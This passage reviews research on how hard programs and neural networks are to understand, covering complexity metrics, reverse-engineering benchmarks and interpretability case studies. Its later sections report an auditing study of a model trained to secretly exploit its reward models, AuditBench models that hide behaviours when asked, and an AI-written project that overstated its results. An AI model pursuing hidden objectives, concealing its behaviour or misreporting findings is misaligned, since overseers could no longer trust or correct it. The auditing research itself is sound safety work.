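The figure of 0.86 may also have little to do with how hard the programs are. The published precision and recall of the prompted models fit their accuracy only if the two columns are swapped. If they were swapped, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 51% of correct outputs and rejected 96% of wrong ones, so it usually answered "no". Given only whether the output was correct, a predictor could then predict this model's success with an AUROC of about 0.79. The learned predictor is given the output, and the same kind of network judged outputs correctly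 81.5% of the time when the researchers trained it to do so. Part of the predictor's advantage therefore probably comes from working out whether the output is correct.

*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, September 2026) found a stronger link between metrics and errors. It tested whether two older models could give the exact output of 300 Python functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was right on 94% of low-complexity functions and 53% of high-complexity ones, and CodeLlama 7B was right on 87% and 47%. Single metrics correlated with correct answers at −0.33 to −0.43. Given how often each model was right, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so one metric predicted errors better here than a whole set did in the other study.

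The tasks explain some of the difference. A model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, which weakens the link between accuracy and difficulty, but it can rarely guess an exact output. The models also had to give the output without writing down any steps, so part of the link may reflect how many steps a function takes, as when people run code by hand.

All 72 high-complexity functions came from two difficult benchmarks, so they may have been hard for reasons other than complexity. The same benchmarks also supplied 22 medium-complexity functions, which allows a rough comparison using the published totals. Within these benchmarks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy falls from 77% on medium-complexity functions to 53% on high-complexity ones, while CodeLlama's falls only from 50% to 47%. Complexity may therefore explain much of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's decline but little of CodeLlama's.

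Other results also depend on the sample. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) compares code metrics with how often models fail to write a correct program. Single metrics explain up to 32% of the variation in failure rates on one benchmark but almost none on two others. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), models translate Python into a formal specification language less successfully when the code has more branches, deeper loops and more variables. These tasks require more than reading code, but the results also suggest that metrics can distinguish very simple code from very complicated code and often fail when the range of complexity is narrower.

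### Recovering a program from its behaviour

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can reproduce a hidden program's behavior without seeing its code. The agent receives records of the program playing a game and can write opponents that force the program into situations that reveal how it plays. The agent must then write a program that makes the same moves. The benchmark has 75 hidden programs from five games. The twelve models tested closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target.

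How well a program played was almost unrelated to how hard it was to recover (a rank correlation of 0.10). This is a reason not to assume that a capable system is complicated. However, the targets were the 15 strongest of 40 programs in each game, and in one game their ratings spanned only 90 points, so including weaker programs might have revealed a clearer relationship.

The benchmark also measures how much AI readers agree on which programs are hard. In poker, the difficulty rankings of the 15 target programs had an average correlation of 0.61 between two models and 0.84 between repeated runs of a single model, Gemma 4 31B. In BattleSnake, another game, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.88. If the other models are as consistent as Gemma, noise explains only part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from different models finding different programs hard. In the other three games, Gemma's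 own rankings changed so much between runs that we can conclude little from low agreement between models.

An AI agent's performance also depends on its tools and reasoning effort. GPT-5.5's average distance from the target behaviour fell from 0.15 to 0.12 when Rahmani and colleagues ran it in different agent software, and to 0.08 when they also raised its reasoning effort.

### Making the same program harder to read

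Differences found by comparing different programs always have other possible explanations. *Obfuscation* largely avoids this problem, because it rewrites a program to make it harder to follow without changing what it computes.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 students to predict the outputs of short functions. Some saw the original code, and others saw versions with meaningless names, misleading names, scrambled control flow, or both meaningless names and scrambled control flow. Accuracy fell from 40% on the original to 31% on the last version, but with about 120 answers per version, this difference could be due to chance. Average time rose from 140 seconds on the original to about 200 on the obfuscated code. The order of difficulty wasn't always as expected, and in Python some renamed versions were no harder than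 the original.

Renaming is especially informative because it doesn't change cyclomatic complexity or Halstead volume, so these metrics can't explain why people took longer on renamed code. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) notes that some experimenters obscure names deliberately to make people work from the structure. Reading code with obscured names is the condition closest to studying a neural network.

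AI agents have taken a similar test on computer chips. A *netlist* lists a chip's logic gates and the wires between them, usually without the designers' names or groupings, which makes it a good analogue of a network's weights. *HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a netlist of about 2,000 parts with eight deliberate faults, and a specification of what the chip should do. The agents had to write tests that exposed the faults or, in a second task, repair the netlist. Two obfuscated versions computed the same function, one with rearranged logic and the other with many intermediate signals hidden.

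Obfuscation had no detectable effect on success. When writing tests, GPT-6.1-sol passed 2 of 5 valid runs on the plain netlist and 3 of 4 on each obfuscated one. DeepSeek-flash passed 0 of 5 on the plain netlist, and 1 of 5 and 0 of 5 on the obfuscated ones. In the repair task, DeepSeek-flash fixed an average of at least 7.5 of the 8 faults in every version, so the scores had little room to differ.

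Zhou and colleagues say that obfuscation did not slow the agents, but their statistical tests compare pass rates and repair scores, not time. DeepSeek-flash took a median of 93 minutes to write tests for the plain netlist, and 155 and 194 minutes for the obfuscated ones. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only five runs per version, and neither DeepSeek-flash's repair times nor GPT-6.1-sol's times rose nearly as much. It is still unclear whether obfuscation slows agents, which matters for a measure based on reading time.

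An agent can also succeed without studying the structure. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions for the test-writing task, the share of GPT-6.1-sol's actions spent analysing the netlist fell from 33% to 2%, with no clear change in its pass rate. It had built its own model of the chip from the specification and compared that model with the chip in simulation. No structural metric could be expected to predict how long that takes. People could attempt similar tasks in *REVERSIM* (2023), an environment for controlled studies of hardware reverse engineering. In it, 47 people with some experience took a median of 53 minutes.

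### When the readers change

Ease of study therefore belongs to a pair, a system and a reader, and a metric that works for one group of readers may fail for the next. Suppose a metric $M$ has a correlation of $r_{MH}$ with the time that human readers take, and human times have a correlation of $r_{HA}$ with AI agents' times on the same systems. The metric's correlation with the agents' times can then be anywhere in the range

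$$r_{MH}\,r_{HA} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{MH}^2)(1 - r_{HA}^2)}.$$

If a metric's correlation with human times is 0.7 and the correlation between human and agent times is 0.6, the metric's correlation with agent times could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. It is certain to be positive only if $r_{MH}^2 + r_{HA}^2 > 1$. Cognitive Complexity had an average correlation of 0.54 with human times, so the correlation between human and agent times would have to exceed 0.84 to guarantee that the metric correlates positively with agent times.

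New models could also change which properties matter. The decompiled code of RPC and Secrets fits easily into the models' context windows. When Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs, the share too large for a million-token window ranged from 1.9% of Linux system programs to 39.1% of Windows applications. Size may make little difference to a model until a program no longer fits in its window, and then a great deal. A larger window would raise that threshold. A study that validates a metric should therefore specify the readers, their tools and how much effort they were allowed. If any of these changes, researchers would need to time new readers on the same reference systems.

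## Records of researchers reverse-engineering neural networks

For neural networks, the closest thing to these timings is researchers' accounts of their own projects. Many papers explain how a network works, but few report how long the analysis took. Some explanations of very small networks turned out to be incomplete, or to hold for only some of the networks that do the same task.

### Addition on a clock face

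One of the best-known successes is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out its algorithm in 2023. The network treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, summarise the steps for inputs $a$ and $b$:

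1. The embeddings, which turn the inputs into activations, contain $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number.
2. The MLP layer combines these into $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$.
3. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

The network does this for several values of $k$ and adds up the results, which widens the gap between the right answer and the others. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. The total of 420° points the same way as 60°, or 2 o'clock, the right answer. It scores 1, but its neighbours score $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$. Adding the scores for $k = 5$ raises the right answer to 2, while no other answer gets more than 1.

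Networks that do this task don't all use the same method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that later researchers named Nanda's algorithm the *Clock* and proposed another, the *Pizza*, for some transformers. The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, concludes that small changes in architecture can switch a network abruptly from one approach to another. Nanda and colleagues' account still holds for the network they studied, but someone who found circles in a second network and looked no further could easily name the wrong algorithm.

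### Three accounts of the same task

Modular addition is a special case of a *group operation*. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of doing two rearrangements in a row. They proposed that the network represents each action $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The logit for each answer $c$ is then the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$ because the matrix is then the identity.

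The evidence for this account looked strong. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, exactly the rank that two particular sets of matrices require. Those two sets explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%, and ablating the parts that the account treats as important destroyed performance.

Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group containing it. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues described further structure that helped reconcile the two accounts, and used it to write a compact proof of the networks' accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times as fast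 as checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues are still investigating which group structures such networks learn.

Anyone timing this work would have to decide whether to stop at the first published account or at the one that supported a proof, well over a year later. The first account had already passed ablation tests, so passing them does not reliably show that the work is finished. A second network may also need its own study, because Chughtai and colleagues found that the choice of matrices varied considerably with the random seed, even though they saw the same general algorithm throughout.

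### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number $x$ at a time and update the activations $h$ of their units:

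$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h + W_{hi}\,x).$$

The smallest network has two units and 10 weights, and takes two numbers as input. It gets about 1 case in 13,000 wrong. ARC explained this by checking the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits of surprise), comparing coefficients in four regions of the input space (4 bits), and noting that two coefficients nearly match in two further regions (22 bits). ARC calls an understanding *full* if the total surprise, here 40 bits, is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

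The 432-weight network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out five of its units. After some rescaling, units 2 and 4 approximately follow the rules

$$h_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4).$$

Starting from zero, the inputs 3, 5 and 4 give the pairs (0, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0). The two activations always add up to the largest number so far. Three more units use this signal to calculate related quantities, such as the largest number excluding one recent input. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

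ARC extended the idea to build by hand a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time. ARC therefore knows a good algorithm for the task but can't match most of the trained network's units to it. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and treating small weights as zero causes larger errors as the analysis reaches more complex units. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still describes such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

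The five units that ARC explained have few strong connections and form a nearly isolated group, as one would expect from the arguments for sparsity and modularity. This is the best example in the record of a structural measure corresponding with understanding. But it comes from only one network, and researchers naturally begin with whatever looks simplest. ARC also doesn't report how many hours it spent on the explained units or on the others.

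Size alone is a poor predictor of how well people understand networks trained on different tasks. In Chughtai and colleagues' network, the two embedding matrices and the output matrix each have one dimension of 120 and a rank of 17, so together they contain at least $3 \times 120 \times 17 = 6{,}120$ weights. That is 14 times as many as in the AlgZoo network, yet people understand the larger network better. Part of the difference may come from the standard used to judge understanding. ARC wants to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights as accurately as testing it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. Explaining 84.8% of the variance in the logits would not meet that standard.

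### Hours per prompt

The most specific figures for effort come from *attribution graphs*, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features as a substitute for the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, a program draws a graph of the active features and how they influence each other, then removes the weakest nodes and connections. A researcher groups related features by hand and tests the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

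For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step path explains only part of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published the same day, gives "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gives about two hours for an experienced person. The figures agree, but people who know the method well gave them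 from memory, and nobody seems to have logged the hours.

These times also leave out most of the work. Researchers first had to train the transcoder and build the software for exploring graphs. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. If a failed attempt also takes an hour and a half, each satisfying account takes about six hours.

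Even the successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and include error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because in the layers before the point where an intervention takes effect, the direct effects agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

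Studying the ordinary model took two hours per prompt, while Gao and colleagues needed a researcher-day per sparse circuit. Each of their circuits covers a whole task, so these times don't show that the ordinary model is easier to study. The tools also differ between cases. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released software that lets anyone generate and explore such graphs for several open models, so people who start now have tools that the first researchers had to build.

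### A modular chip and the wrong methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that people already understood, to see whether the methods would reveal its design. The system was the MOS 6502, a processor that ran early home computers and video games. Enthusiasts had photographed its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that reproduces the voltage on every wire. Its design has clearly separate modules, such as registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic.

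An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do general jobs such as adding, but they would look specialised by a measure of causal locality across inputs, and someone might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

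Measurements of activity had similar problems. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the five examples that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting it. A method for finding a few signals behind all the activity identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing, but it did not show how the processor carries out an instruction.

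These methods failed even though the chip is modular, but that doesn't show that the chip is hard to study, since engineering students learn how it works. Jonas and Kording point out that starting a game uses many functions at once, and that ablation would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. A researcher who suspected an adding circuit could have designed a test in which the chip only added. The study is better evidence against collecting measurements without a hypothesis than against reverse engineering in general.

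### The cases side by side

The table includes one of Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits for comparison. A blank cell means that there is no reported figure.

| Case | Size | Structural measure | Reported effort | Completeness and later corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | One-layer transformer, 113 numbers | Several frequencies | | Some other architectures use a different algorithm |
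| Rearranging five objects | At least 6,120 weights | Embeddings of rank 17 out of a possible 120 | | Rival account in 2023, fuller account in 2024 |
| AlgZoo, two numbers | 10 weights | Explanation with 40 bits of surprise | | Full by ARC's standard |
| AlgZoo, three numbers | 32 weights | | | More or less full |
| AlgZoo, ten numbers | 432 weights | 5 of 16 units known to be sparsely connected | | Partial |
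| Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt | | | 1–2 hours, plus checks | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts |
| Sparse code model, quotation marks | Circuit of 12 nodes | 9 edges | About a researcher-day | Does not fully pass causal scrubbing |
| MOS 6502 processor | 3,510 transistors | | | Standard neuroscience methods missed the known design |

Only the sparse circuit has both a structural measure and a time, so this record can't be used to calculate a correlation between the two. Adding the missing values would not be enough, because each row uses a different measure and a different standard for calling something understood. The same network could count as understood under one standard but not another, whether the standard is ARC's estimate of accuracy, a fit to the logits or a "satisfying" graph.

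The published record is also selective, because researchers mostly write up networks that they managed to explain. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples a biased sample. The record contains few networks that nobody could understand in ten years, so it is of little use for testing whether a measure can separate those from networks that take a month to understand. ARC's report on a network it could not explain is valuable for this reason, and a log of the hours spent on abandoned projects would be too.

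### Looking for a hidden objective

Team exercises avoid some of these problems because the organisers know the answer and can count the failures. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue the secret goal of exploiting known flaws in the models that score its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

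Such a game can't easily provide the timings a metric needs. People can play only once before they know the answer, their skills vary, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

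If the runs were independent, at least one of just four agents would be right 43% of the time. Either the agents tended to fail together or the step that combined their findings sometimes discarded the right one. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may do worse on a new model.

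Sheshadri, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, offer a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked, and use an investigator agent to compare auditing tools. The same set could help researchers test structural measures, by scoring each model's sparsity or modularity and correlating the scores with the agent's success. With 56 models, a correlation of about 0.26 would be statistically significant. However, models with the same starting weights probably still have similar structures after training on a new behaviour, so the scores might vary too little to show a correlation.

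None of these exercises relates an agent's success to the size or sparsity of the circuit behind the behaviour. Success may not depend on either, because an agent can find a hidden goal by asking good questions or reading the training data. Similarly, some of the agents studying chips succeeded without analysing the wiring.

### Rerunning interpretability studies

A published account helps later readers only if it is correct. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI evaluator that reads a study, runs its code and tests whether the findings hold for new data or models. The paper applies the evaluator to 30 interpretability projects, 10 written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the agents' projects replicated known results, and the other half addressed open questions.

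Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In one replication, an AI wrote that the results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's performance. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of ablating a random one, so the circuit would have failed Li and Subramani's test of necessity. One human-written project included a notebook file that would not open.

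These failure rates don't mean that nine in ten published explanations are wrong. Two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, and many failures involved missing packages or files. A project also had to pass every check in all three runs of the evaluator. A sound project facing ten checks, each with a 5% chance of a false failure per run, would fail at least one check 79% of the time.

People using the same checklist averaged 2.2 hours per project, and often took more than 3.35 hours on the human-written ones. The AI evaluator usually took under 30 minutes on the AI-written projects and about an hour on the human-written ones. It caught 67 of the 87 problems people found and reported 51 more. The comparison is rough because the three human judges helped write the study and only one judged each project. Still, Bai and colleagues show that checking someone else's account can take longer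 than the one or two hours Lindsey and colleagues give for reading an attribution graph. A measure of time-to-understanding that leaves out checking could miss more than half the work.

### Whether to aim for a full account

Researchers disagree about whether complete reverse engineering is the right goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, say that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. In their view, large models are complex systems, and there may never be an account of a model's parts that is short enough for people to grasp. They prefer to start from a model's overall behaviour and the broad patterns in its activations.

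In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The company's interpretability team later described its approach as pragmatic. The team starts from a concrete safety problem, measures progress on a task with a checkable result, and uses the simplest method that works, even if it reveals no mechanism.

Other researchers still think mechanisms are worth the effort of studying. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that interpretability could help where the law requires explanations of decisions, and could let scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that there is a well-defined sense in which an explanation can fit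 a network well or badly. Lindsey and colleagues expect a model's mechanisms to become harder to guess in advance as models improve, so they think researchers will need tools that can reveal mechanisms they didn't anticipate.

ARC agrees that the field is far from fully understanding even its small networks, but concludes that researchers should spend more time on them. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a full account of a language model would have to explain how it does such tasks. ARC aims to find an algorithm that uses a network's structure to estimate quantities such as its accuracy. ARC calls this aim ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because no person would need to follow the explanation.

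Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that reverse-engineering neural networks has produced no insight seems too strong. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they set out to show that it doesn't plan ahead, but found that it often picks candidate rhymes before starting a line. When they suppressed the word "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. But complete accounts of how a network works are rare even for networks with a few hundred weights, so there is little evidence yet that anyone could produce one for a large language model.

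The researcher's goal also determines what a measure of ease of study should predict. For a pragmatic researcher, it should predict the time needed to answer a particular question, such as whether a model has a hidden objective, and for someone who wants a complete account, the time needed to explain everything important. In the 432-weight network, the sparse units would help anyone studying the running maximum, but the dense units still hinder a full explanation.
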